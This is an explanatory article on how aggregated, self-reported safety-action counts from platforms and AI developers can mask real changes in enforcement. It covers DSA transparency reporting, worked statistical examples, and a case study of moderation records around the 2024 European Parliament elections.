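# Can published AI incident and safety-action counts hide changes in developer behaviour?

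## What social media platforms and AI developers publish about their own safety work

Social media platforms and AI developers regularly publish figures on their own safety work, such as the number of posts they removed, accounts they banned and suspected crimes they reported to an authority. Regulators, journalists and researchers rely on these figures because outsiders have few other ways of seeing how a company treats its users. Laws require some of the figures, but companies publish others voluntarily and could stop.

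A chatbot company might report banning about one million accounts from January to June and about one million from July to December. The totals could match because the company's conduct did not change, because its number of users doubled while it banned half as large a share of them, or because it banned heavily until October and then almost stopped in the weeks before a national election. The totals would be accurate in each case, but a reader could not tell from them alone which had happened.

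The bans in this example are *safety actions*, which are steps a company takes against a user, an account or content. Other examples are removing a post and reporting a user to the police. A *safety-action count* is the published number of safety actions of one kind in one period. These counts are *self-reported*, meaning that the company decides what to count, does the counting and publishes the result. They are also *aggregated*, meaning that they combine many actions into one number and leave out the details of each, such as the day, the reason and the country.

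An *incident* is, roughly, an occasion on which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, although the bodies that collect incidents differ on what counts. A safety action is something a company does. A company can have many incidents and take few safety actions, or the reverse. A *high-stakes period* is a limited time when a change in safety conduct matters most, such as an election campaign or the aftermath of a serious incident. It is usually much shorter than the six or twelve months that a published total covers.

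### Transparency reports under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has the fullest rules on publishing such numbers. Its Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation that has applied in full since 17 February 2024, covers companies that transmit, store or spread other people's content online. These companies must report publicly on their content moderation, which means finding and restricting content that is illegal or breaks their own rules. They do this through two main channels, which differ in how readers can use them.

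The older and more familiar channel is the transparency report, in which a company periodically publishes totals of its own safety actions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, every "intermediary service" must publish one at least once a year, and some types of service must report more than others, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Hosting services, which store material for their users, must include the number of notices they received about content. Online platforms, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores, are hosting services that also spread the material to the public. They must also report their out-of-court disputes with users and the number of people they suspended for misusing the service. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform. A small enterprise has fewer than 50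 employees and at most €10 million in annual turnover or balance sheet total, according to the Bulgarian Communications Regulation Commission's *Exclusion of micro and small enterprises*.

A platform or search engine counts as "very large" when it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and the Commission has formally designated it. Services report their own user numbers, which they must publish every six months, and the Commission may also consult other sources. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed three very large search engines and 25 very large platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Very large platforms and search engines must report at least every six months instead of every year, and they must describe their moderation staff, including the staff's qualifications and the languages they work in.

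Article 15 of the Act, in the text from the Council of the EU, specifies what goes into the reports. A company must give:

- the orders it received from national authorities, by type of illegal content and by country, with the median time it took to act on them;
- the notices it received from users and others about allegedly illegal content, what it did about them, and whether it acted on the basis of the law or of its own terms;
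- the measures it took on its own initiative, by type of violation, by how it detected the content and by the type of restriction;
- the complaints it received against its decisions, and how often it reversed itself;
- its use of automated tools, with indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error.

A reader can learn from a well-completed report how many items a platform removed for one kind of violation and how many of its decisions it later reversed, but not when in the reporting period those removals and reversals happened.

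In the first years, each very large service reported on a cycle that started from the date of its own designation, and companies used their own formats and categories. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template and common dates. Very large services now report on January to June and July to December, all others report on the calendar year, and all have two months after the period ends to publish. Companies had to use the template for data from 1 July 2025 onwards, and the first reports using it appeared in February 2026. A very large service's figures for an election in early February may not appear until the end of August, and they are combined with its figures for the rest of January to June.

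The same regulation lets companies replace a published report to correct an error or reflect a change in how they calculate a figure. They must clearly mark the new version and keep every version public for at least five years. Anyone comparing figures from two half-years therefore has to check that both use the same method.

### One record per decision: the Transparency Database

The second channel covers individual decisions. If a hosting service considers content illegal or contrary to its terms and therefore removes or demotes it, stops payments connected with it, or suspends the account behind it, Article 17 requires the service to send the affected user a *statement of reasons*. The statement must describe the restriction, its duration and, where relevant, the territory it applies to. It must also explain the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, and the law or contract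 term the service relied on.

Online platforms must also send each statement of reasons, without undue delay and without personal data, to the European Commission, which has collected them in a public Transparency Database since 25 September 2023. At first only very large platforms filed, but since 17 February 2024 the duty has covered all online platforms except micro and small enterprises. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that cloud and web-hosting companies must also give their users a statement of reasons but do not file it, because they store material without spreading it to the public. The front page of the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* has shown about 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms over six months.

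Suppose that a platform's software flags a post as hate speech on 5 June and the platform deletes it. The database lists the deletion in a separate row, in a file for the day the platform submitted it, with fields for the type of restriction, the ground and the use of automation. In the transparency report, the same deletion adds one to a half-yearly total. Researchers can use the rows to count deletions by week, separate automated decisions from human ones, or examine a single category in the two weeks before a vote. They cannot do this with the half-yearly total unless the company has already broken it down that way.

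A report can break down its counts in several ways and still omit the breakdown a reader needs. HIIG's *Counting without accountability?* (2025), an analysis from a Berlin institute for internet research, describes how Facebook's 2024 reports listed the orders it had received by country in one table and by type of content in another. The tables were not linked, so a reader could not work out, for example, how many orders about terrorist content had come from Italy.

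Itemised records also have gaps, some of which follow from the wording of the Act. Platforms issue a statement of reasons only when they restrict something. If moderators look at a post and leave it up, no row appears, so the only trace of a platform becoming more lenient is missing rows. Platforms also have no duty to issue a statement when they lack electronic contact details for the user, when the content is deceptive high-volume commercial material (in effect, spam), or when they acted on an authority's order. The database does not contain the moderated posts, so outsiders can read the reason a platform gave but cannot check it against the content. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, add that platforms had no obligation to record the language of what they moderated. That makes it hard to isolate the debate in one country, particularly when a platform applies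 its decisions across the whole EU.

The rows are publicly available only for a limited time. A statement drops out of the database's search function after 180 days. The daily files stay online for 540 days, about 18 months, and then go into the Commission's internal storage, while aggregated statistics remain on a public dashboard for five years. On that schedule, the files from June 2024, the month of the last European Parliament elections, left the download page by the end of 2025. Researchers who did not save copies now have only totals for that month, not the individual decisions.

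Itemised records are also self-reported, just as totals are. They usefully show readers more of what the platform recorded, but a platform that misclassifies its decisions will do so in both its individual statements and its report.

### What AI developers publish

AI developers mostly publish totals and selected cases. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, posts half-yearly figures in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) for banned accounts (11.4 million in the first half of 2026), appeals by banned users, and successful appeals. It also counts its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for suspected child sexual abuse. Anthropic says it enforces several sets of rules, including its usage policy and its list of supported regions, but it does not break down the ban total by rule set.

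OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a similar page called *Trust & transparency*. It gives half-yearly numbers for child-safety reports and for government requests for user data, but no total of banned accounts, so readers cannot use these pages to compare the two companies' bans.

Both companies also publish threat reports, which describe particular groups of users whom the company caught misusing its models, often with detail about how a scam or propaganda campaign operated. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), part of a series that began two years earlier, has case studies of scams, covert influence operations and one "virtual targeting" operation. The company chooses which cases to write up, so a drop from seven cases in one edition to four in the next would be very weak evidence that misuse fell or that enforcement weakened.

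Some governments also require developers to notify them of serious events, as California does for the largest developers, but these reports do not automatically become public. Outside organisations compile incident databases, largely from news coverage. The best known is the AI Incident Database, and the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, runs another. These databases do not rely on developers to report their own incidents, but they are likely to miss events that no journalist hears about. An *incident count*, the published number of events that meet some definition of an AI incident, can therefore rise because the press has become more interested in AI.

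### Required and chosen disclosures

| Disclosure | Form | Who publishes it | Required or chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report under the Digital Services Act | Totals, yearly or half-yearly | The company | Required, except of most micro and small enterprises |
| Statements of reasons in the Transparency Database | One record per decision | The Commission, from platforms' filings | Required of online platforms, with the same exception |
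| Ban and child-safety totals on a company's website | Totals, half-yearly at Anthropic and OpenAI | The company | Chosen |
| Threat report | Selected cases | The company | Chosen |
| Incident report to a government | One report per event | Often nobody; the authority holds it | Required in some jurisdictions |
| Incident database | One entry per event | Outside organisations | Chosen by the compilers; the company has no say |

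The child-safety figures do not fit neatly into this scheme. The safety action they count is compulsory, because US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know of it, but developers choose whether to publish the totals every six months.

Figures that the Act requires are more stable than those a company publishes by choice, so they make it easier to follow the company's conduct over time. The required figures have fixed periods and, since July 2025, fixed categories. A company can redefine, split, merge or drop a voluntary figure without having to explain why. But the required figures cover only services that fall within the law, which can be a small part of an AI developer's business.

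AI developers already file some reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the Act's general duties for online search engines since 2024 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 will add to those duties. Anthropic published a report in February 2026. According to the accompanying overview, *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (Anthropic, 2026), it covers only the Claude.ai features that fall within the Act. Anthropic also remarked that the official templates do not always suit such a service.

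Anthropic thus publishes two sets of numbers on its own enforcement, one voluntarily and one because it is required to. The voluntary set covers the company's products in general by calendar half-year, while the required set covers part of one product in the EU from May to December 2025. Subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful figure for the rest of the business, and neither set has a monthly breakdown that would let a reader match the dates.

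## How a true total can hide a change in conduct

*Aggregation masking* is a real change in a company's conduct that a published total fails to show, although the company truthfully reported every action in it. Three conditions must hold:

- The company's conduct changed. Conduct covers what the company itself controls: its rules, its detection tools, the number and speed of its reviewers, and its *enforcement threshold*, which is how serious a case must be before the company acts on it.
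- The actions in the total really took place, and the company counted them under the same *reporting definition* as before. This is the rule that says what to count, in what unit and under which category.
- The published figure stayed within its *ordinary variation*, which is how much it usually moves from one period to the next when conduct does not change.

Whether a total hides a change depends partly on how finely the figures are broken down. A change that disappears in a worldwide half-yearly total may be obvious in a weekly count for one country. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026), a study of moderation around the 2024 European Parliament elections, warns that aggregate counts and coarse labels may conceal real adjustments by platforms.

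### Omission, relabelling and no change

Another cause of a misleading total is *omission*, in which the company acts but the action never enters its records. *Managing Opacity* (Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi, 2016), a paper on transparency in organisations, explains that an action becomes data only when somebody records it. For example, if someone who would normally attend a meeting is deliberately excluded and the minutes do not mention it, nobody can discover the exclusion from the minutes.

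Meta's page *Content actioned* defines the company's main moderation count for Facebook and Instagram. When Meta disables an account, everything in it becomes inaccessible, but Meta counts only the items it found to be violating and explicitly acted on. If Meta began disabling whole accounts where it used to delete single posts, its count of removed content could fall while more content disappeared. Breaking down the published count would not reveal the uncounted items, because the count never included them.

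*Relabelling* is a change in the reporting definition. If Meta removes a Facebook post with four photos, it counts the post and each photo, for a total of five pieces of content. An Instagram post counts as one, however many photos it has. Applying the Instagram rule to Facebook would lower the Facebook total without any change in what Meta removes. Relabelling can also move items between categories. Meta assigns content that breaks several rules to one primary violation, usually the most severe, so a new ranking of severity would raise some categories and lower others. Meta revised its counting method in July 2018. A reader who does not know the date of such a revision may mistake its effect for a change in enforcement. Stohl and colleagues describe the same problem in historical social statistics, where governments redefine their categories.

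The total may also be level because nothing changed. The total alone cannot rule this out, so anyone who claims that it hides a change in conduct needs separate evidence of that change.

### What goes into a count

It helps to write a safety-action count as a product of the steps that lead to it:

count = sum over categories of (users × violations per user × share detected × share acted on × share recorded)

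The categories are kinds of violation, such as spam or hate speech, and the formula assumes one action per case. Only some of the factors are the company's conduct:

- *Users* are mostly outside it. A service can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to safety.
- *Violations per user* mainly reflect what users and attackers do, although a company can lower the number by preventing abuse.
- *Share detected* is largely conduct, since it depends on the company's tools and staff. It also falls when abusers get better at hiding.
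- *Share acted on* is conduct. A company that raises its enforcement threshold lowers this share.
- *Share recorded* is reporting practice. Omission lowers it.

A service with 50 million users and one violation per hundred users would report 150,000 actions if it detected 60% of the violations, acted on half of those and recorded every action. Many other combinations give the same total, so an outsider who sees only the total cannot tell which one produced it. Even the company does not know every factor. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, distinguishes counted facts, such as the number of removals, from quantities that nobody can observe, such as the number of wrongful removals. By the same standard, a company can only estimate the share of violations it detects, because it can count the ones it detected but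 not the ones it missed.

Crime researchers have long dealt with counts like these. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) explains that a crime enters police statistics only if somebody reports it and the police decide to record it. It cites research on Kensington in which the police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. Recorded crime would be too low in both groups, for different reasons. The paper combines reporting and recording into one rate because local police forces almost never release the data needed to separate them.

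Changes in how events are recorded can alone move a national total. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) found in *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* that recorded crime, excluding fraud and computer misuse, had risen gradually since 2015, largely because the police had improved their recording. In a separate statement, OSR called recorded crime a better indicator of police activity than of trends in crime.

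The number of safety actions a company takes is a poor guide to its strictness, because it also depends on how many violations occur. For long-term crime trends, OSR prefers a survey that asks people about crimes they have experienced, since changes in reporting and recording do not affect it, but few safety-action counts have an equivalent.

### Four invented examples

All the numbers in the following four examples are invented.

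#### Dilution

Suppose a platform takes 10 million safety actions in a half-year, and 10,000 of them concern false claims about an election. Before the next vote, it lowers its enforcement threshold for such claims, and the number of these actions triples to 30,000. If nothing else changes, the total rises by only 0.2%, to 10.02 million.

The total changes by the category's share multiplied by the change in the category, which here is 0.1% × 200% = 0.2%. To raise the total by even 5%, the platform would have to act on 510,000 election cases, 51 times as many as before. A separate count of election cases would show the tripling immediately. A specific election label and a small total similarly helped Tessa and colleagues spot a surge at LinkedIn in September 2024.

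Researchers who map disease face the same difficulty. *Spatial measurement errors in the field of spatial epidemiology* reviews work showing that combining cases into larger areas made tests less able to detect local clusters, and that the loss grew as the areas got larger.

#### Offsetting

Suppose one kind of abuse rises from 100,000 cases in one half-year to 200,000 in the next. Meanwhile, the company moves many of its reviewers to other work, and the share of cases it detects falls from 80% to 40%. It acts on every case it detects and records every action. It therefore counts 80,000 actions in each half-year, but the number of cases it misses grows from 20,000 to 120,000.

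The reader needs a *denominator*, a quantity to divide the count by. Here, that is the number of cases of abuse. A separate line for this kind of abuse would not help, because it would also show 80,000 twice.

The total would also be 80,000 if abuse doubled and the reviewers could never handle more than 80,000 cases. This would not be masking, because the company would have changed nothing, but the victims of the missed cases would be just as badly off.

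#### Averaging over time

Suppose a company normally takes 100,000 enforcement actions a week, or 2.6 million in a half-year of 26 weeks. If it doubled its enforcement in the two weeks before an election, the half-yearly total would rise by 7.7%, to 2.8 million. A yearly total would rise by only 3.8%, and if one week fell in June and the other in July, each half-yearly total would rise by that amount too. Stopping all enforcement for two weeks would lower the half-yearly total by 7.7%. If the company postponed two weeks of removals until after the vote but still made them before the period ended, the total would not change.

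In *The Granularity Paradox*, a study of forecasting, Moreira (2026) compares this kind of aggregation to a low-pass filter, which smooths out brief swings and leaves the long-term trend. Totals also omit how quickly platforms respond. Meta acknowledges that its count does not reflect how long it took to find a violation, and *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that aggregated reports often omit when interventions happened, although timing may affect how well moderation works.

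Counts over longer periods can still reveal a pattern. Cheng and Adepeju (2014), in *Modifiable Temporal Unit Problem (MTUP) and Its Effect on Space-Time Cluster Detection*, searched a year of London crime records for clusters, using daily, weekly and monthly counts. The four shoplifting clusters in the daily data also appeared in the monthly data, which revealed two more. For burglary, however, each of the three time scales produced a different cluster. The researchers kept the location of every crime and used no period longer than a month, so their data were much more detailed than a half-yearly total. Their results suggest that monthly figures with a detailed breakdown could reveal a lasting change.

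#### Mix shift

A company reviews 100,000 flagged accounts in each of two half-years. Software flags some of them, often wrongly, and human investigators flag the others. Between the two periods the company raises its enforcement threshold, so it bans a smaller share of both groups.

| Flagged by | Accounts before | Ban rate before | Accounts after | Ban rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 90,000 | 10% | 50,000 | 8% |
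| Investigators | 10,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 40% |
| Both | 100,000 | 14% | 100,000 | 24% |

The ban rate fell by a fifth in each group, but the overall rate rose from 14% to 24% because a much larger share of the flagged accounts now came from the group with the higher rate. This is a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a real example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The death rate among known cases was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

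The overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by the size of each group. It can rise while both group rates fall only if the mix of groups changes and the range of group rates before the change overlaps with the range after it. In the example, the overall rate had to lie between 10% and 50% before the change and between 8% and 40% after it, so it could rise.

A jump from 14% to 24% would probably exceed ordinary variation, so the reader would see a change but get its direction wrong. If the investigators' share of flagged accounts had grown only from 10% to 18.75%, the overall rate would have stayed at exactly 14%, which is masking in the strict sense.

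The encyclopedia cites simulations that put the probability of a full reversal at no more than about 3%, though it adds that this depends on how realistic the sampling assumptions are. More often, the overall figure only understates or exaggerates the change. Agarwal and colleagues warn of a related error in measuring appeals: a rate measured across several languages or policy areas limits only their average, so the rate in one of them could be much worse.

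### The smallest visible change

Whether a reader would notice a 7.7% rise depends on how much the total usually moves. Hospitals and factories judge such changes with control charts, which are line graphs with an upper and a lower limit. Figures between the limits are consistent with ordinary variation, while a figure outside them suggests that something specific has changed. The limits usually lie three standard deviations above and below the mean (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026, *The I′-chart*). For a series of single figures, they are the mean plus or minus 2.66 times the average difference between one figure and the next.

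Suppose a platform's half-yearly total averages 10 million and typically differs from the previous one by 500,000. The limits would be 8.67 million and 11.33 million, so the smallest visible change would be about 13.3%. Two weeks of doubled enforcement would stay well within the limits, and it would take about three and a half weeks to cross them. In the dilution example, election cases would have to grow to about 134 times their original number. In the offsetting example, even the narrowest limits would not reveal the change, because the total does not move.

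Even a very large total can hide a change in conduct, because real totals usually vary much more than they would by chance alone. Violations come in waves, and companies adjust their tools. Statisticians call this extra variation *overdispersion*. If safety actions were independent random events, a total of 10 million would have a standard deviation of about 3,200, the limits would lie only 0.1% from the mean, and the 20,000 extra election cases would stand out. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* explains that with very large samples, textbook limits lie too close together, so too many figures look like signals. The ordinary variation of a total therefore has to be estimated from its own history.

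That history is short for most published totals. Anhøj and colleagues say that control limits become less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 observations. Half-yearly reports would take at least ten years to supply that many, and the EU's common template has so far covered only two half-years. A reader with two figures can calculate one difference but cannot tell whether it is typical. Outsiders also have to assume that the company's past conduct was stable. If it often changed, those changes get counted as ordinary variation and make the limits too wide.

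Control charts are also poor at detecting small or gradual shifts, such as a detection rate that falls by one percentage point every half-year. A lasting shift can still appear as a long run of figures on one side of the mean, as it did when Anhøj and colleagues simulated a shift of one standard deviation. Two unusual weeks before an election are too short to produce such a run in half-yearly data.

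A rate based on fewer cases varies more, so the limits used to judge it should be wider. The same researchers plotted the average blood sugar of children at a Danish diabetes clinic, and April 2020 appeared abnormally high. Far fewer children than usual had visited during that first month of lockdown, and April fell within the limits once they allowed for this. The limits for a ban rate in a small country or a single week need the same adjustment.

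### Prevention and sudden jumps

A company that gets better at preventing abuse has less to remove. *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?* (Schultz, 2019) describes how Facebook (now Meta) blocked some attempts to create fake accounts, disabled other accounts at sign-up, and removed more once they began to misbehave. The published count of disabled accounts left out the blocked attempts. Schultz, then the company's vice-president of analytics, estimated that there were millions of blocked attempts a day but wrote that Facebook could not know the true number, because it stopped whole ranges of internet addresses from reaching the site.

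If Facebook had blocked more accounts and disabled fewer as a result, its count would have fallen even though it had become stricter. Readers would notice a clear fall, so this would not be masking, although they might well mistake the fall for leniency. If new attacks happened to push the count back to its usual level, they would mask the stricter conduct. The count would omit the blocks in either case, so omission and masking can occur together. A design change that made fake accounts less profitable would leave no action to record and would appear in the formula only as fewer violations per user.

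A count can also jump when conduct has not changed. Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) reported that the company disabled 1.2 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2018 and 2.19 billion in the first quarter of 2019. It attributed the rise to automated attacks that tried to create accounts in bulk. Meta also gives a hypothetical case in which spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. Meta removes all the posts once it detects the link, so the count rises sharply without any improvement in enforcement. The count may then fall sharply even if detection gets better. A rise in an AI developer's bans, such as Anthropic's, could have a similar cause.

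If Facebook's explanation was right, its conduct did not change. But such jumps make other changes easier to miss, because they widen the ordinary variation in the total. Schultz wrote that simple attacks "can totally dominate our numbers". If, in early 2019, Facebook had missed 50 million well-disguised accounts that it would have caught a year earlier, readers could not have told from a total that had just risen by almost a billion. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still tells readers to expect the number of disabled accounts to vary, because attackers are unpredictable.

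Schultz recommended looking instead at *prevalence*, the estimated share of active accounts that are fake. Prevalence measures what is left after enforcement, so better prevention lowers it and accounts that Facebook disables within minutes do not affect it. In the offsetting example, a good estimate of prevalence would have exposed the missed cases. But it is still the company's own estimate, and Facebook's included harmless accounts, such as a personal profile made for a pet. The company also has an interest in attributing a falling count to prevention and a rising one to attackers. Both explanations fit the formula, so readers need other evidence to check them.

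### Masking without intent to conceal

A total can mask a change in conduct without anyone intending it. EU law sets a half-yearly reporting period for very large platforms, so two weeks of lax enforcement are not visible in the six-month total. In the offsetting example, the company's managers could see a steady 80,000 and believe that nothing had changed.

Stohl and colleagues distinguish *inadvertent opacity*, in which important information gets lost among everything else disclosed, from *strategic opacity*, in which an organisation discloses a great deal to bury something. Tessa and colleagues likewise say that platforms may leave details out of their records deliberately or because of gaps in internal reporting.

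A company could use the same arithmetic to hide a change deliberately, for example by postponing removals until after a vote or by choosing from the start to publish election cases only within a larger category. Its totals would look the same as those of a company that did these things for innocent reasons. To establish intent, an investigator would need evidence of how the company made its decisions, such as internal messages or testimony from staff.

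## Moderation records around the 2024 European Parliament elections

Voters across the EU elected a new European Parliament on 6–9 June 2024, less than four months after the Digital Services Act began to apply in full. These were the first European elections for which large platforms had to file a record of almost every restriction they imposed, so researchers could check whether enforcement changed around the vote.

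Tessa and colleagues looked for changes in moderation around the elections at the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. They downloaded 1.58 billion statements of reasons from the Transparency Database, covering 1 March to 31 October 2024, although the figures they give for the individual platforms add up to only about 1.33 billion. They found no meaningful change, with one exception at LinkedIn. They could not tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or had made changes that the database did not show. Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, had reached the same conclusion from the same records with fewer statistical methods.

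### What the platforms said they did

Every year, very large platforms must assess the risks their services pose, including risks to elections, and publish what they did to reduce them. Tessa and colleagues read the assessments the eight platforms released between August 2024 and January 2025. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, which have a very wide reach and carried political advertising in the EU, reported the most election measures. Snapchat, TikTok and X came in the middle. LinkedIn and Pinterest reported less, saying that people use them for work or leisure, not politics. Across the assessments, platforms claimed to have increased their monitoring, set up dedicated teams and introduced automated tools.

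Some companies also announced moderation figures. TikTok said it removed 43,000 pieces of content under its misinformation rules and more than 2,600 under its civic and election integrity rules in the four weeks up to and during the elections (RTÉ, *TikTok removed 43,000 pieces of misinformation content ahead of elections*). YouTube (2024) reported that by 9 June it had terminated more than 1,000 channels and removed more than 140 videos related to the EU elections. Meta removed more than 170,000 advertisements from Facebook and Instagram in the EU under its misinformation policy between January and June (Ó Fathaigh, 2024, *Latest reports under the Code of Practice on Disinformation*).

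Other measures would not by themselves add rows to the database, which covers only restrictions. YouTube showed its election features, such as panels on how to vote, 1.1 billion times. Ó Fathaigh reports that Google ran short video advertisements warning people in five countries about common manipulation techniques, and that 23 national election authorities could report content to Meta through a dedicated channel. TikTok set up a "Mission Control Centre" in Dublin.

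Even the removal figures do not show that enforcement increased, because the announcements give no figure for an ordinary month. The 43,000 pieces of misinformation that TikTok removed in four weeks might be its usual number.

### Trends in volume and delay

The researchers began with the number of statements each platform filed per day and its daily average *delay*, which they defined as the number of days between an item's publication and the platform's action against it. A platform that worked harder during the elections might file more statements or act sooner. Neither figure shifted visibly around either vote, although several platforms had abrupt jumps at other times.

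To look for slower changes, they divided the eight months into three phases:

- 1 March to 5 June, the 97 days before the parliamentary vote
- 10 June to 17 July, the 38 days between the two votes
- 19 July to 31 October, the 105 days after the vote on the President

The researchers left out the voting days to avoid spurious fluctuations. They also removed outliers and put the platforms' data on a common scale, since some platforms file millions of statements a day and others about a thousand. Then they split each series into a trend, a regularly repeating pattern, and *residuals*, the irregular movements left over.

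The *trend slope* is the rate at which the trend rises or falls. It does not reveal whether the movement was steady, so the researchers also calculated a *Trend Strength Index*:

Trend Strength Index = 1 − Var(residuals) / Var(trend + residuals)

Var stands for variance, a measure of how widely figures spread around their average. Suppose the trend and residuals together have a variance of 10. If the residuals alone have a variance of 1, the index is 0.9 and the trend is strong relative to the residuals. If they have a variance of 9, the index is 0.1 and the trend is weak. Even a tiny rise scores close to 1 if it is smooth enough, so a high index does not mean a large change.

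Six of the eight platforms, most notably Facebook, had a higher slope for volume between the two votes than before the first. The trend between the votes was notably steady at Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and X. LinkedIn and YouTube had slightly falling trends that hardly changed. In the third phase, slopes generally came down again.

This looks like adaptation, and Tessa and colleagues write that the higher slopes indicate stronger moderation efforts. Yet they call the changes modest and conclude that the platforms showed no meaningful signs of adapting. These statements are in tension, but there are good reasons to treat the slopes as weak evidence of adaptation.

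The middle phase begins after voting ended. The campaign, when false claims about how to vote could do the most harm, falls at the end of the previous phase, which started in March. Platforms may have reacted late, but extra removals after 10 June could not have protected the vote.

The middle phase is also short. If daily figures are equally noisy throughout, a slope estimated from 38 days is about four times as uncertain as one estimated from 97. If each platform's slope were equally likely to go up or down, at least six of the eight would go up by chance about one time in seven.

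The database opened in September 2023, so there was no earlier year to show whether a rise in June and early July happens every summer. The slopes also do not match the platforms' accounts of their own efforts. Pinterest reported few election measures but had a steady upward trend, while YouTube reported many and had no such trend. The results can fairly be called "modest", but they do not show that volume stayed flat.

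The researchers also compared the platforms with one another using *dynamic time warping*, which stretches or squeezes one series in time to fit another and measures the remaining mismatch. The platforms' volumes were less alike between the votes than before them. This makes a common response to the elections less likely, though individual platforms could still have responded differently.

#### Did platforms catch up afterwards?

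Average delays grew at Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat and YouTube after the elections, especially from late August to early September. Platforms may have left election content alone during the campaign and dealt with it later, which would explain both the steady volume of moderation in June and the longer delays in September.

To test for a late clean-up, Shahi and colleagues plotted the date of every action against the date the user posted the item. A late clean-up would appear as a cluster of actions from early September onwards on content from June and July. They found such a cluster only at LinkedIn. At Facebook, many actions throughout the period concerned items about a month old, perhaps because the company reviews content in scheduled batches.

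Delay here runs from when a user publishes something, not from when the platform learns of it, so a post that a platform finds after two months and deletes within a minute has a delay of two months.

#### Dates on which the pattern shifted

*Change-point detection* finds dates on which a series settles into a new pattern. The researchers used the Pruned Exact Linear Time (PELT) algorithm, which divides a series into stretches that are each as uniform as possible. It penalises every extra division to avoid marking small fluctuations as changes.

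For volume, the dates that recurred were 29 June, at five platforms, and 19 July, at three. Tessa and colleagues connect 29 June with new EU sanctions against Belarus and 19 July with the worldwide computer outage caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update. They suggest that both events could have increased online activity and therefore moderation.

These connections are speculative. The researchers started from the dates and then looked for news on or just before them, and nearly every day in 2024 had some. The election could explain 19 July about as well, since that was the day after the vote on the Commission President. The researchers also list X among the platforms whose delay shifted on each of three dates, yet they found that X reported a delay of zero throughout. These results seem inconsistent, because a constant series has no change points.

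### Eight unusual days

A short burst of election enforcement might not affect a trend, especially once outliers are removed. The researchers therefore ranked the sharpest peaks in the daily figures by how far each rose above the surrounding figures, and examined eight of the top 15. They compared each peak day's records with those from the two weeks before and after, looking at the violation, the type of content, the rule the platform cited and the use of automation.

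| Platform and date | What the records of that day concerned | Link to the elections |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, 8 May | Illegitimate job offers, where it usually restricted advertisements | Impossible to tell |
| TikTok, 10 May | Mass suspension of accounts for use outside the service's purpose | Impossible to tell |
| X, 27 June | Synthetic content, much as on other days | None visible |
| YouTube, 21 July | Advertisements for "other restricted businesses" | Impossible to tell |
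| Pinterest, 21 August | More graphic violence and less pornography than usual | None visible |
| LinkedIn, 11 September | Comments containing election misinformation | Strong |
| Facebook, 29 September | Accounts that broke a broad section of Meta's terms, as on other days | Impossible to tell |
| YouTube, 30 September | Fraudulent advertisements | None visible |

None of the eight peaks fell between 11 May and 26 June, which included the last weeks of the campaign and the vote.

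Shahi and colleagues found about 12,000 records with impossible dates among those TikTok filed on 10 May, roughly 0.1% of its total for that day. This implies that TikTok filed around 12 million records at this peak, more than four times its daily average. The records show that TikTok suspended a large number of accounts, but not whether these belonged to spammers, children or people impersonating politicians.

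### Why the LinkedIn exception was visible

On 11 September, LinkedIn restricted an unusually large number of comments and filed them under "negative effects on civic discourse or elections", a category that platforms rarely used. Human reviewers made almost all the decisions. The average delay was about 45 days, far longer than normal for LinkedIn.

Tessa and colleagues date the comments to mid-July, between the two votes, and treat this as further evidence of a link to the elections. But 45 days before 11 September is 28 July, ten days after the vote on the Commission President, and comments from mid-July would have been almost 60 days old. The mid-July date and the 45-day figure could both be right if the latter is an average that includes newer content restricted on the same day. The category also covers any election, and France had held parliamentary elections on 30 June and 7 July,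 while the American presidential campaign was under way. LinkedIn was almost certainly acting on election misinformation, but that misinformation may not have been about the European Parliament.

Size partly explains why the clearest sign of election enforcement came from a platform that had described politics as marginal to its service. The table below shows each platform's average daily records over the 245 days of the study, and how much a hypothetical 1,000 extra actions would add to an average day.

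| Platform | Records, March–October 2024 | Average per day | Effect of 1,000 extra actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 646.1 million | 2.6 million | +0.04% |
| Instagram | 300.8 million | 1.2 million | +0.08% |
| Facebook | 260.2 million | 1.1 million | +0.09% |
| Pinterest | 81.9 million | 334,000 | +0.3% |
| YouTube | 36.3 million | 148,000 | +0.7% |
| Snapchat | 2.3 million | 9,400 | +11% |
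| X | 628,000 | 2,600 | +39% |
| LinkedIn | 293,000 | 1,200 | +84% |

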